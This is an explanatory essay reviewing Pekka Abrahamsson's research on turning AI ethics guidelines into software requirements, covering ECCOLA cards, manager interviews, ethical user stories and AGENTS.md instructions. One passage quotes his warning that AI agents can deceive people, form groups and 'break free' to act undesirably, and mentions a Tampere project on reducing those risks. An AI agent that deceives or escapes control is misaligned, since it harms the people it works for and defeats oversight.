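# Pekka Abrahamsson's work on AI ethics as software requirements

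## From AI ethics principles to software requirements

Pekka Abrahamsson is a Finnish professor of software engineering. With various colleagues, he has studied how to turn general values for artificial intelligence, such as fairness or privacy, into instructions a software team can carry out. He received his doctorate from the University of Oulu in 2002. Research.fi's *Abrahamsson Pekka*, his entry in a Finnish research database, lists posts in Finland, Italy and Norway before he worked at the University of Jyväskylä from 2017 to 2022. He moved to Tampere University in 2023. Tampere University's *GPT-Lab* describes the research group he founded there that June, which applies generative AI to software engineering.

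Much of the work on ethics dates from Abrahamsson's Jyväskylä years, and Ville Vakkuri, a researcher there, is the first author of most of the early papers. By 2023 the collaborators had spread out. *Implementing AI Ethics* (Agbese, Khan and Mohanani, 2023) gives a Tampere address only for Abrahamsson, its fourth author. Mamia Agbese and Rahul Mohanani were at Jyväskylä, and Arif Ali Khan was at Oulu.

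In the 2010s, governments, companies and professional bodies published AI ethics guidelines, most of them lists of principles that AI systems should respect. A 2019 review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena covered more than 80 guidelines. Abrahamsson's work addresses the difficulty of turning such principles into software. Suppose a city library wants an app that uses machine learning to suggest books to its members, and has signed up to a guideline that requires AI to be transparent. The developer could add a line under each suggestion explaining why it appears, write a notice about which loan records the app uses, or build a page where the library publishes its tests of the system. Each option requires different software, and the guideline gives her no reason to prefer one of them.

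According to *Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now* (2021), guidelines often supply the "what" but leave out the "how". Lu, Zhu and colleagues at the Australian science agency CSIRO reached much the same view in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2023), writing that without further guidance, principles leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms".

### What the early company studies found

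In 2019 and 2020 Abrahamsson's group studied what the guidelines had changed at companies. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five firms that developed AI, including a small healthcare software company and a consultancy with more than 100,000 employees. All six agreed that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but said no when asked whether their AI development practices did so.

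The interviewers otherwise mostly avoided the word "ethics" and asked practical questions, such as whether anyone could trace a design decision to the person who made it. They then used a model of commitment that Abrahamsson had published in 2002 to compare people's concerns with the actions they had taken. People at all five companies were concerned that their own developers might not understand how the system worked, but only three companies had taken clear action.

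*Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), a companion study, examined three healthcare prototypes through eight interviews. The team building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation made sure it understood its algorithms and data because transparency was a formal project requirement. The teams building a speech-based diagnostic aid and an indoor navigation tool had no such requirement. They used other suppliers' components as black boxes and did not pursue transparency, although the diagnostic aid's developers acknowledged that it might matter.

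This is the closest the early studies come to testing whether a written requirement makes a difference, but the test is weak because the marginalisation team also had strong mathematical skills and worked with algorithms it already knew. It might have done the same without the requirement.

The broadest evidence comes from *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 211 companies, 106 of which developed AI products. According to *Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now*, the survey showed that AI ethics guidelines had had no notable effect on industry practice. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson had predicted poor uptake in *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019) because an earlier experiment by other researchers found that the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect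 on how developers behaved. The fieldwork predates both the EU's AI Act and the spread of large language models, so it doesn't show how companies behave today.

### The vocabulary of requirements

A requirement states what a system must do, or a quality it must have, precisely enough for someone to check the finished product against it. For the library app, "Show each member five suggested books" is a functional requirement because it describes something the app does, while "Show them within two seconds" is a non-functional requirement because it specifies how well the app must do it. Security and reliability are usually non-functional requirements too.

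Requirements engineering means finding out what people need from a system, writing it down, checking it and keeping it up to date. Much of this work is settling conflicts. For example, librarians may want an app to learn from ten years of loans while some members want the library to delete their records, and somebody has to decide which wish goes into the specification.

Most software teams today use some form of agile development. They work in short cycles, called sprints, and revise the plan after each one rather than fixing the whole specification at the start. A product owner keeps an ordered list of upcoming work, called the backlog. Many of its entries are user stories, which are short requirements written from the perspective of the person who benefits, such as "As a library member, I want to reserve a suggested book from my phone, so that it is waiting for me when I arrive." Abrahamsson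 worked on agile development before he turned to ethics. In 2004, he and others proposed Mobile-D, an agile approach to building mobile applications, and his group's later tools for ethics also fit into sprints and backlogs.

Agbese and colleagues define an ethical requirement as a requirement for an AI system that derives from AI guidelines, principles or ethical codes, much as a legal requirement derives from law. The word "ethical" describes only the requirement's source, not its form. In the library app, the principle of privacy might lead to the requirement "remove a member's loans from the training data within 30 days of a request", which a tester can check like any other function.

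### Seven requirements and eleven principles

For its list of values the 2023 paper relies on the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. The guidelines start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and arrive at seven requirements. Agbese and colleagues match the seven with the eleven principles that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had found across the world's guidelines:

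| Requirement in the EU guidelines | What it covers | Principles matched with it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; people able to supervise the system | Freedom and autonomy; dignity |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fall-back plans, accuracy, reliability | Non-maleficence (avoiding harm); dignity |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; quality of data and access to it | Privacy |
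| Transparency | Traceability, explanation, communication | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility, participation of those affected | Justice and fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | Beneficence (doing good) |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, trade-offs, redress | Responsibility |

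The table includes eight of the eleven principles, with dignity in two places, and omits trust, solidarity and sustainability. Leaving out sustainability is odd, because the same paper lists it first when describing what societal and environmental well-being covers. The table is best read as a rough guide to which terms are related.

The word "requirement" can also mislead. In the EU guidelines it means a broad demand such as transparency, and no tester could check the library app against that. To an engineer, the seven requirements are still principles, and somebody has to break them down further. Companies seem to have found some of them harder to take up than others. In 2022, Vakkuri and co-authors compared the practices of 39 companies working with AI against the list and found that the companies did not tackle well-being or diversity and fairness, the demands most novel to software development.

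### ECCOLA

The group tried to supply the "how" with ECCOLA, a deck of cards for software teams. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2020, *ECCOLA*) drew the deck's content mainly from the Trustworthy AI guidelines and from Ethically Aligned Design, the guidelines of the engineering association IEEE. The deck has 21 cards in eight themes, and each card covers one narrow topic. The data theme, for example, has separate cards for privacy, data quality and access to data.

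A card has a short motivation, a list of questions headed "What to do", a practical example, and blank space for notes. Questions on the communication card include whether users learn enough to understand how the system works, whether they know they are dealing with an AI, and what happens to their feedback. The example contrasts a clear statement of what data a product collects and why with a phone app's notice that it needs the camera and storage, which gives no further explanation. The cards contain questions rather than answers because Vakkuri and colleagues think correct answers are rare in ethics.

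In *ECCOLA*, a longer journal version, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2021) describe a routine that a team repeats every sprint. The team first chooses the cards that matter for the coming work and briefly notes why it left out the others. The library's developers, about to build the suggestion screen, might choose the cards on explainability and communication and leave environmental impact for later. While they work, they keep the cards at hand and write down what they discussed and did. At the end of the sprint, they check whether they took the actions they had planned, then revise the selection. Others can later inspect the notes to see the team's choices and trade-offs. A product owner is also meant to write non-functional user stories from the discussion, a practice the researchers later developed into ethical user stories.

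ECCOLA's loose format came out of earlier failures. The group had previously required student teams to use RESOLVEDD, a decision procedure from business ethics. The students talked more about ethics, but their commitment vanished once the tool was no longer compulsory. The first versions of ECCOLA prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. 27 student teams on a course about autonomous shipping found this too heavy and picked out individual cards instead, so the designers dropped the sequence.

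Later trials were small: two members of a blockchain project, who used about six cards per iteration, then eight researchers at a conference workshop, then two companies in 2020. The students' notes show that teams changed their product ideas after working through the cards. It is unclear whether the products would have turned out more ethical, and Vakkuri and colleagues concede that nobody has a benchmark for "sufficiently ethical" against which to measure a method.

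Some descriptions of the deck give 22 cards in nine themes instead of 21 in eight. The extra card comes from *Governance in Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) by Agbese, Alanen and colleagues, which Abrahamsson did not co-author. They compared the deck with eight recordkeeping principles and found that 12 of the 21 cards had nothing on how long to keep records or how to dispose of them. So they proposed a ninth theme, governance, with a single card on those two matters, and left its evaluation to later work. The numbering starts at zero, so the twenty-second card is number 21. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) still describes 21 cards in eight themes.

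A more formal route is IEEE 7000, an engineering standard from 2021. An organisation that follows it identifies the values stakeholders attach to a planned system, ranks them with management's agreement and traces them into system requirements. The process involves everyone from top management to the development team, while ECCOLA is a tool for developers and product owners.

### The argument for putting ethics in the requirements

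"AI ethics should be in the requirements", wrote Vakkuri and colleagues in 2020, in terms that the developers also understand. They do not set the reasoning out formally, but across the early papers it runs roughly like this:

1. Requirements drive development: a team spends its time on what the project formally asks for.
2. Guidelines state values, and a value is not yet something a team can build or test.
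3. Developers seldom turn values into requirements unprompted, even when they think the values important.
4. A company cannot hand the job to an outside ethics expert.

Ethical principles that never become requirements are unlikely to reach the finished system, so the people who write requirements should include them in words developers can work with.

The interviews and the survey give decent support to the claim that developers seldom translate ethics principles into requirements themselves. The claim that requirements drive development rests mostly on common sense about software projects, with some support from the three healthcare prototypes. It also needs qualifying, because some of what ethicists ask for gets built as ordinary good engineering, without being labeled as ethics. Several of the companies interviewed in 2019 made development more transparent by documenting their code and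 running audits, but they did so for customers or for their own purposes.

The group has not been consistent about outside experts. In the five-company study, Vakkuri and colleagues thought that developers could not do a full ethical analysis alone, and that a company might even hire ethics experts to do it. A year later they wrote that hiring an expert does not implement ethics. One can reconcile the two positions by having the expert do the analysis and the team write the requirements, but the group would then need to explain how the expert's analysis reaches the team.

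Strict regulation had already turned many ethical matters into fixed requirements for the healthcare company in the same study, and its developer remarked that "we consequently think about these things [ethics] even less". This is hard to reconcile with Vakkuri and colleagues' conclusion that regulation raises developers' awareness of ethics. A requirement can ensure a minimum standard but also remove the occasion to ask what else might go wrong. ECCOLA's open questions offer some protection against this, provided that the team keeps asking them after writing its user stories.

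Some values also cannot be turned into software requirements. Vakkuri and colleagues regard trustworthiness as a feeling in the user, which no developer can build in directly. The argument also does not address who decides which requirements get time and money. That decision is largely up to managers, ten of whom the group interviewed for its 2023 paper.

Agbese and colleagues count worries about superintelligent AI and a resulting technological singularity as part of AI ethics but place them outside the scope of their study. Abrahamsson has since warned about AI agents, systems that pursue goals autonomously. In Tampere University's *Professor Pekka Abrahamsson wants AI research to be visible* (2025), he said that people can use agents to deceive others, and that agents can form groups and "may break free to carry out undesirable actions". He takes part in EVIL-AI, a four-year Tampere project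 led by Henri Pirkkalainen, which looks for ways to identify and reduce such risks before agents become part of everyday life.

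## What ten Finnish software managers understood by ethical requirements

Developers usually need a manager to give them time to build an ethical requirement into a product. Agbese and colleagues found few studies of how managers think about such requirements, because most research had looked at developers and their tools. For their 2023 paper, they interviewed ten middle and senior managers, each from a different Finnish software company.

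### How the study worked

Two of the researchers started with their industry contacts, who introduced them to others (snowball sampling). They approached 13 people, three of whom could not take part. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and nine took place over Zoom. They were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer had a list of questions but could follow up on the answers.

Agbese and colleagues wanted to know what managers understand by ethical requirements, what value they see in them, how to increase that value, how companies implement such requirements now, and how they could do so in practice.

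"Value" has a particular sense here. The researchers use the term "ethical requirement value", which they base on the engineering standard IEEE 7000, for the significance of an ethical requirement to the people with a stake in a product. It shows in which AI projects an organisation chooses, and it need not be financial. Suppose the supplier of the library's suggestion app rejects a cheaper design because it could not delete a member's loans on request. Deletion then has ethical requirement value for that supplier, even if it brings in no extra money. (The standard has a confusingly similar term, "ethical value requirement", for a requirement that serves a value stakeholders hold.)

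The first author labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes, and a second researcher reviewed the result. They merged two overlapping themes, leaving five, one for each research question. They found no new labels after the eighth interview, which researchers often take as a sign that they have done enough interviews. This is weaker evidence with snowball sampling, since people who know each other may well think alike.

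### The five findings

**Managers' understanding was fragmented.** The head of an IT services company had no specific AI ethics but tried to "operate within the moral principle that we have", which Agbese and colleagues class as ordinary business ethics. Another manager called ethics one of the "ilities", engineers' slang for qualities such as reliability and usability. The head of a software services company cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example. Others talked about business risks or companies' existing governance structures.

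The word "fragmented" overstates how much these answers conflict. Deleting a library member's loan records is both a technical function and a way to avoid a scandal, and in some circumstances it is also a legal duty. It is more telling that none of the managers quoted in the paper named an AI ethics guideline.

**Ethical requirements had technical and regulatory value but no financial value.** An IT consultant said that customers who do not demand ethics "are not ready to pay for that", and that the consultant was therefore not ready to build it. But the consultant began the same answer with "It depends on the market", and a consumer electronics executive thought that ethics could add business value if a company advertised it well. The quotations support only the narrower finding that these managers saw little demand for ethics yet.

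Agbese and colleagues conclude that ethical requirements would gain value if companies sold them as sustainability initiatives or treated them as protection against business risks. The consumer electronics executive said that companies care about green values only because "their customers demand it and a little bit of legislation".

**Companies implemented ethical requirements as legal requirements.** One manager with large corporate customers said "the GDPR is almost like an everyday thing for us". A manager at a video surveillance company called compliance a "hygienic issue" that all big companies had to take care of. The consumer electronics executive disliked this reliance on government and preferred to leave the matter to consumers.

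**Companies could use their existing management tools to apply ethical requirements.** One manager suggested attaching checklists to the frameworks that companies already use for business and compliance risks, which seemed "most natural to that". The head of the IT services company said the principles "are nothing new, they are already there". Agbese and colleagues built their Ethical Requirements Stack on this idea. It is more a proposal than a finding, though, because none of the quoted managers described a company that had put AI ethics into its risk management.

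### What the managers left out

Agbese and colleagues compared the answers with the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The table below follows their comparison except on transparency, where one quotation seems to fit the requirement better than they say.

| EU requirement | What the quoted managers said about it |
|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | The GDPR came up repeatedly, as a definition of ethics and as daily practice |
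| Technical robustness and safety | Reliability, technical quality and business risk |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Green values, mostly as a comparison |
| Accountability | General business ethics, a loose match |
| Transparency | One remark about documenting and explaining systems |
| Human agency and oversight | Nothing |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Nothing |

The consumer electronics executive made the remark on transparency, listing "how well we can document and explain the functionality of a system" among non-functional qualities. Agbese and colleagues classify this as a technical view of ethics and match it with robustness. But the EU guidelines define transparency in terms of explanation and traceability, so at least one manager had the principle in mind without naming it.

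The evidence for including well-being is weaker. When the managers brought up green values, they were mainly suggesting that ethical AI might one day sell as green energy does. They did not say that AI systems should use less electricity or do more for society. Agbese and colleagues go from this comparison to proposing that companies implement ethical requirements as sustainability requirements, which is a different idea and needs its own evidence.

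The managers did not mention fairness, which is striking because biased algorithms were already a familiar news story. The reason may lie with the managers themselves or with how they understood the interviewer's questions.

### How much ten interviews can support

The researchers based their questions on two earlier frameworks for managing a product portfolio, or deciding which products a company should develop and keep. Such questions invite answers about money. When one manager names "the profitability of the product portfolio" as a key driver, and another says the company created its software because of the "market potential", they seem to be explaining how they choose products in general. Agbese and colleagues use both remarks as evidence of how to make ethics more valuable, which may be a sensible inference but is not one the managers drew themselves.

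Agbese and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are few and that all of them were in Finland. They add that their results agree with the wider literature. There are other reasons for caution:

- Three of the ten appear in the list of interviewees as consultants, including the one behind the main quotation about financial value. A consultant may know many companies well but does not necessarily control the budget of any of them.
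- One interviewee was a practitioner from the authors' own research group, who took part in a trial run of the questions. The researchers kept this interview because they made almost no changes to the questions afterwards. That shows that the questions were usable, but a colleague may already have known what the researchers meant by ethical requirements.
- The paper gives no count of how many managers held each view, and it does not quote the only product management director in the sample at all.

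Another problem is that two quotations each appear under two different interviewees. One, which includes the words "the guideline is GDPR, we follow those rules that are in there", appears under interviewee 6, who worked in video surveillance, and again, as part of a longer answer, under interviewee 4, who ran the IT services company. The other, a sentence about the ethical risks that decision-makers should consider, appears under interviewees 9 and 4. Both duplications are in the preprint by Agbese and colleagues and remain in the published version.

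A third attribution looks doubtful. A quotation attributed to interviewee 4 opens with "I was talking about the green values", but the only other passages on that subject come from interviewee 1, the consumer electronics executive. If the speaker was interviewee 1, all the quoted support for the sustainability proposal comes from one person.

The finding about law survives these errors, since at least three managers from different companies spoke of regulation in passages that nobody else shares. The sustainability proposal is much less secure. (The editing was careless elsewhere as well: the paper attributes the "defeat device" emissions scandal to Volvo, while the article it cites has Volkswagen in its title.)

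### Does ethics have to pay?

The managers argue that a company builds what customers will pay for, so customers have to want ethical products first. Agbese and colleagues partly agree. They suggest turning ethical requirements into something a company can sell, and cite research in which sustainable business practices strengthened a firm's reputation and increased demand.

But they also cite people who reject this way of thinking. Thilo Hagendorff, an AI ethicist, argued in 2020 that managers want AI for its profits and are unwilling to implement ethical principles, which most businesses ignore because nobody enforces them. He concluded that society should be wary of leaving AI ethics to companies. Soenke Ziesche argued that the importance of ethical requirements should rest on human values and not only on money. Agbese and colleagues concede that executives who value AI ethics mainly for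 profit may be far from understanding its effects on society, but they still recommend making the business case.

That choice can be defended on practical grounds, because managers control the budgets and a requirement adopted for profit protects people just as well as one adopted for nobler reasons. The problem is requirements that would never be profitable. The supplier of the library app sells to the library, not to its members. If the app makes poor suggestions to members who read in a minority language, they may never find out that others get better ones, so no demand for fairness reaches the supplier.

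Appealing to risk does not close this gap, because the managers meant risks to the market or the enterprise. Agbese and colleagues liken these to the EU principle of preventing harm, but the two overlap only when somebody discovers the harm and can make the company suffer for it.

Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, offer a better explanation of the managers' attitude than greed. They collected 54 survey responses and interviewed six people in the UK from start-ups, large technology companies and the public sector. Of the survey respondents, 91% thought it very important to design AI products ethically. However, when asked which principles their companies claimed to follow, 41% named privacy and security and only 7% named autonomy and solidarity. Survey respondents and interviewees both found it hard to justify the extra cost without a clear return. Morley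 and colleagues argue that no company in a competitive market can afford to bear such costs alone.

This would explain why privacy does so well in both studies, since data protection law imposes the cost on every competitor. It also suggests that the managers equated ethics with law less out of ignorance than in response to their situation.

Still, Morley and colleagues do not think that legal compliance is enough. They write that the law defines what a company could do but not what it should do, and that new laws take a long time to arrive. An AI product can comply with every law and still be hard to justify ethically. Agbese and colleagues report that Luciano Floridi, one of Morley's co-authors, has also argued that the GDPR has ethical considerations built into it. These views are compatible, since a law can include some ethical considerations and leave out others.

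Insurance might cover the rest. Several of the people Morley and colleagues interviewed suggested making AI companies insure against ethical harms. Harm to outsiders, such as the neglected library members, would then cost the company money whether or not its customers cared. Morley and colleagues leave open whether this is feasible.

### A larger survey, with prompts

Abrahamsson also co-wrote *AI Ethics* (Khan, Akbar and colleagues, 2022), which reports a survey of AI practitioners and "lawmakers", a group that includes lawyers. Between September 2021 and April 2022, the researchers received 107 responses, 99 of them complete, from 20 countries. They showed respondents 21 principles and 15 challenges from an earlier literature review and asked how far they agreed that each mattered.

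Khan and colleagues gave people a list of principles, and transparency drew the most agreement (77.8%), followed by accountability (71.7%) and privacy (69.7%). The Finnish managers had to say for themselves what ethical requirements meant to them, and in their interviews privacy dominated and transparency barely came up. Most people will agree that transparency matters when they see it on a list, and almost everything on this list drew high agreement. The interviews are probably a better guide to what managers think of unprompted, which is closer to what happens in a planning meeting.

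The answers about challenges bear more directly on the business case. A lack of ethical knowledge ranked first at 81.8%, followed by a lack of legal frameworks (69.7%) and of monitoring bodies (68.7%). Business interest ranked last of the 15 challenges in both groups, although 37 of 52 practitioners and 19 of 29 lawmakers agreed it was one. Perhaps people who build AI systems feel commercial pressure less directly than the managers who set their budgets. The practitioners also ranked the lack of legal frameworks and monitoring bodies higher than the lawmakers did, so the managers were not alone in looking to the law for direction.

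The two groups add up to 81 people, not 99, and Khan and colleagues do not explain the missing 18. For transparency, 77 people in the two groups agreed, which is already 77.8% of 99. If these figures were right, none of the other 18 agreed. An error in the counts or the group sizes seems more likely. The broad ranking may well hold, but small differences between the groups deserve little weight.

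### Whose job is it?

Agbese and colleagues spoke to one person per company, so they could not check whether the developers there shared their managers' views. *Implementing AI ethics in practice and the question of ’who?’* (2025) is a multiple case study based on interviews with managers and developers at three companies. The researchers asked them who handles AI ethics, who they expected to handle it in future, and who ideally should. The companies divided the work differently, and the researchers derived a framework with four general ways of assigning it.

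Three companies are enough to show that arrangements vary, but not which are common or which work best. The variation affects how to interpret the Finnish study. If a company leaves ethics to its developers, a manager who talks only about the GDPR may not know what the developers do. If the manager is responsible for ethics, the same answer suggests that nobody is dealing with ethical issues beyond the GDPR.

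Only 13% of respondents in the survey by Morley and colleagues thought that the executive team should have some responsibility for ethical design, and 24% wanted everyone involved to share it. Computer Weekly reports that few companies other than large technology vendors have a chief AI ethics officer. In the same article, Brandon Purcell of the research firm Forrester says that companies tend to avoid the word "ethics" because it can imply one particular set of norms, while multinationals deal with many cultures. The Finnish managers may prefer words like "risk" and "governance" for a similar reason.

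### More law to comply with

Since the interviews, the EU has passed the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its first rules for general-purpose models that August. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules require human oversight, technical documentation and checks for bias in data, which the ten managers barely mentioned or left out. A manager who treats ethics as a matter of law would therefore have to address more ethical issues, at least for high-risk products, which would probably not include the library's suggestion app.

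*Navigating Compliance* (Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), which Abrahamsson co-wrote, is a guide to the Act for small and medium-sized companies. It explains how to work out a system's risk category and the duties that follow, and provides risk checklists and steps for internal audits. Smaller companies may need this help. Agbese and colleagues cite research from 2018 which found that such firms struggled with the GDPR and complied mainly because they feared the penalties.

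The guide also presents compliance as a possible competitive advantage that strengthens customers' trust. That could work for a company that complies earlier or more visibly than its rivals. But the managers in the 2023 study described the GDPR as something every big company has to follow, which makes it hard to stand out by complying.

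## Writing an ethical requirement as a user story

*Making ethics practical* (Halme, Jantunen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a format for writing ethical requirements, called the ethical user story. It is a user story with an ethical motive and a note of which part of an ethical framework it relates to. Abrahamsson is the last of the paper's five authors.

Abrahamsson and his colleagues chose user stories because many developers already write them, and because writing them takes discussion. Ordinary user stories could hold the same content, but a separate type of story for ethics makes it easier to see afterwards what a team did about it.

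### From a motive to a requirement

The process has five steps:

1. Somebody has to want an ethical system. This may be the customer, as it was in the paper's main example. The people involved then agree on what they hope to achieve.
2. They choose an ethical framework to help them decide which issues matter. It can be a method, a set of guidelines or even an ethical theory, but it should fit the project as closely as possible.
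3. They discuss the planned system with the framework in hand and make notes. Halme and colleagues advise against going straight to requirements.
4. They turn the notes into stories. Each story has the usual role, goal and reason, then acceptance criteria, which state when the work is done, and an "ethical reference", such as the number of an ECCOLA card.
5. Developers derive functional and non-functional requirements from the stories and build them into the product.

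On paper, the ethical reference is the only new element. With it, someone can later trace a feature back to the concern behind it.

The group's earlier papers treated ethical stories as non-functional requirements, but the 2024 version allows functional ones too.

### The concerned passenger

The main example comes from a project to digitalise port terminals in Finland, with ten industrial partners and five research institutes. The partners planned to use AI to manage ship turnaround, truck traffic and passenger flow. In the workshop on passengers, someone wrote "Could there be privacy problems". The note appears in the appendix to a preprint by Halme, Agbese and colleagues (2021), *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories in SMART terminal*.

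The researchers turned this note into a story about a passenger who wants to make sure the system does not store data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal it. The ethical reference is ECCOLA card 7, on privacy and data. The questions on that card include what personal data the system collects, why, and who makes the decisions.

The story has three acceptance criteria:

| Acceptance criterion | What a developer could test | What stays vague |
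|---|---|---|
| Data collection and storage follow the GDPR | Single duties, such as deleting a record on request | Whether the whole system complies, which is a legal judgement |
| The privacy policy is "communicated and in action" | Whether passengers see the policy before they book | Whether they understand it, and what "in action" means |
| Identifying data is anonymised or destroyed "within the legal time frame" | Whether a test passenger's record is gone after a given number of days | The number of days, and which data counts as identifying |

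The deadline is the weakest point. The GDPR sets no general number of days but lets an organisation keep personal data for as long as its purpose requires, so the criterion depends on what "unnecessarily" means in the story. Somebody has to decide what the terminal needs the data for, a question that Card 7 raises but the story leaves open. A tester could check a criterion such as "delete number-plate images 24 hours after the ship leaves".

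Another story from the same workshop is much easier to test. It began as a note about what happens if passengers refuse permission to use their data, and whether the terminal should then deny them the service. In the finished story, a booking site manager wants passengers to agree to the terms before they book, and nobody can complete a purchase without accepting them, which a tester could check in a minute. But the story settles the ethical question in the terminal's favour, and its only stated reason is to avoid breaking the law.

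### Three rounds of stories

Halme and colleagues developed the format through design science research, in which researchers build a practical tool, try it out and revise it. They went through three rounds and analysed 689 user stories.

| Phase | Who wrote the stories | Stories | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 student teams, nine with ECCOLA and six without | 298 | A six-week course project for a real company |
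| 2 | 27 of the same students, working alone | 137 | A hypothetical system |
| 3 | Eight researchers, using notes from three workshops with 51 participants | 254 | The harbour project |

In phase 1, teachers and researchers scored the stories with INVEST, a checklist for whether a story is independent of others, negotiable, valuable, estimable, small and testable. Many of the stories they considered ethical scored well. This mattered to them because teams are thought less likely to implement badly written stories.

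In phase 2, three evaluators judged whether each story had an ethical component. Two more then scored all the stories again, and the five discussed the unclear cases. They concluded that 54 of the 137 stories had an ethical component.

The students took 18 minutes on average to write a story, based on times that 21 of them reported for 102 stories. The times differed between writers, ranging from 6 to 37 minutes, but ethical stories did not seem to take longer than others. These times exclude group discussion. The harbour workshops lasted between one and a half and two hours. If each of the 51 participants attended one workshop, together they spent roughly 18 to 24 minutes of working time per finished story before anyone began to write.

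The workshops produced 367 notes. In the passenger workshop, 193 notes led to 125 stories, and the researchers discarded notes that were too vague, some only one word long.

The paper describes the eight researchers as developers in the project. *Ethical User stories*, a 2022 workshop paper by Halme, Agbese and colleagues, gives their backgrounds. Most worked in the university's AI ethics lab, and four had no work experience in software development. Some found it hard to write stories for a setting they did not know. Phase 3 therefore shows that ethics researchers can turn an industrial project's concerns into stories, but it does not yet show that the project's own developers can. The students in the first two phases, however, managed without ethics experts.

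### How the definition changed

After phase 1, the researchers thought of an ethical user story as a well-written, human-centred one. The 54 stories they selected in phase 2 had an ethical motive, a link to the framework and a focus on the end user.

The harbour project then produced stories that were largely technical. In one, a developer wants to know the cameras' parameters to build a surveillance system that security staff can rely on. Halme and colleagues therefore dropped the focus on end users. Any story, however technical, now qualifies if it has an ethical motive and refers to a framework.

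This is sensible because a story about backups can protect passengers without mentioning them. But a reader often cannot see the motive in a technical story, so only the reference shows that the story is ethical.

The harbour stories suggest that a card number is not enough to show the ethical issue in a user story. Under card 7, on privacy, the 2021 preprint lists a story about a dock worker who wants to display loading times on digital boards to avoid repeated questions. Under card 5, on traceability, a security officer wants an AI system to help find a certain face so that staff can stop that person in the terminal. ECCOLA's traceability card is about why an AI system acts as it does, while the note behind this story was about tracing people and vehicles. Helping the police may be a good reason to track someone, but the story conflicts with what the concerned passenger wants, and the card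 number does not show that conflict.

The partners responsible for passenger flow chose the cards on traceability, privacy, system security, system safety and auditability. They chose no card on fairness, although the preprint warns of AI's record of unfairness over ethnicity, gender and race. At least one user story, however, requires unbiased data.

### Did ECCOLA make the stories more ethical?

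The 2024 paper does not show that students with ECCOLA wrote more ethical stories than the control group. It does not break down the 54 ethical stories from phase 2 by group, and phase 3 had no control group. Even with a breakdown, the phase 2 comparison would be partly circular, because the evaluators used ECCOLA to decide which stories were ethical.

The best evidence is the group's first analysis of the phase 1 stories. The researchers classed 61% of the ECCOLA teams' stories as human-centred, compared with 31% of the control teams' stories. The control teams had cards about writing user stories but nothing on ethics. The researchers took the difference as a sign that ECCOLA made teams consider ethics more, but they later removed human-centredness from the definition.

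The same analysis found that security came up in 15% of stories in both groups, although the ECCOLA teams had a card about it. Their cards on privacy and reliability also made no clear difference to the stories' themes. The ECCOLA teams scored higher on INVEST, at about 61% against 53%, but they also had more experience of agile development. On this evidence, ECCOLA may lead people to write more about users, but it has not been shown to do the same for ethics.

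Halme and colleagues acknowledge that they used only their own framework, ECCOLA. They say they chose it because all three settings involved AI, they knew of no other suitable framework, and they wanted to study it further. They recommend trying others. They also accept that people can write an ethical story without a framework, but argue that doing so systematically takes intent, and that any framework is better than relying on personal convictions. This is a fair case for using a framework, though having a card number does not by itself make a story ethical.

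Only phase 1 provided evidence on whether teams built what they had written. The teaching staff checked the students' systems against the acceptance criteria and found that the students had implemented ethical stories. The system in phase 2 was hypothetical, and nobody tracked what happened to the harbour stories. The harbour partners had not yet validated those stories when the 2022 workshop paper came out.

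Halme and colleagues reply that their main contribution is the concept, and that the studies serve at least as a proof of concept. For the later phases, they assume that well-written stories are more likely to get built. A company short of time may still put a well-written privacy story at the bottom of its backlog. Halme and colleagues name prioritisation as a subject for further research.

### Instructions for coding agents

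Some developers now write ethical requirements for AI coding agents as standing instructions in a text file, often named AGENTS.md. The file is kept with the project's code, and the agent loads it at the start of each session. For *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026), Treude, Baltes and Cheong looked for such files with ethical content in May 2026. They inspected 25 repositories and picked out six examples. The paper cites ethical user stories as an earlier way of turning principles into something a team can work with.

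One file includes the instruction to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", but Treude and colleagues find it unclear what an agent would do differently because of it. Another file lists test names, including John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel, with an instruction to check whether people with the same qualifications get different outcomes. This instruction works like an acceptance criterion and is more precise than any in the concerned passenger's story.

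Six hand-picked examples cannot show how common such instructions are. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, followed in October. It used language models to classify 40,079 instruction and settings files from 8,893 repositories, and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories. Its definition is looser than the one for ethical user stories. It counted any instruction whose content matched one of Australia's AI ethics principles, so a rule to keep passwords out of the code counts as privacy and security even if the rule's author never thought about ethics.

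The name test is unusual. Gao and colleagues read 93 files on fairness. Most were about translation and accessibility, and none dealt with discrimination or bias. With rules like these, an agent working on the library's suggestion app would translate the menus into a minority language, but nothing would prompt it to check whether readers of that language get worse suggestions.

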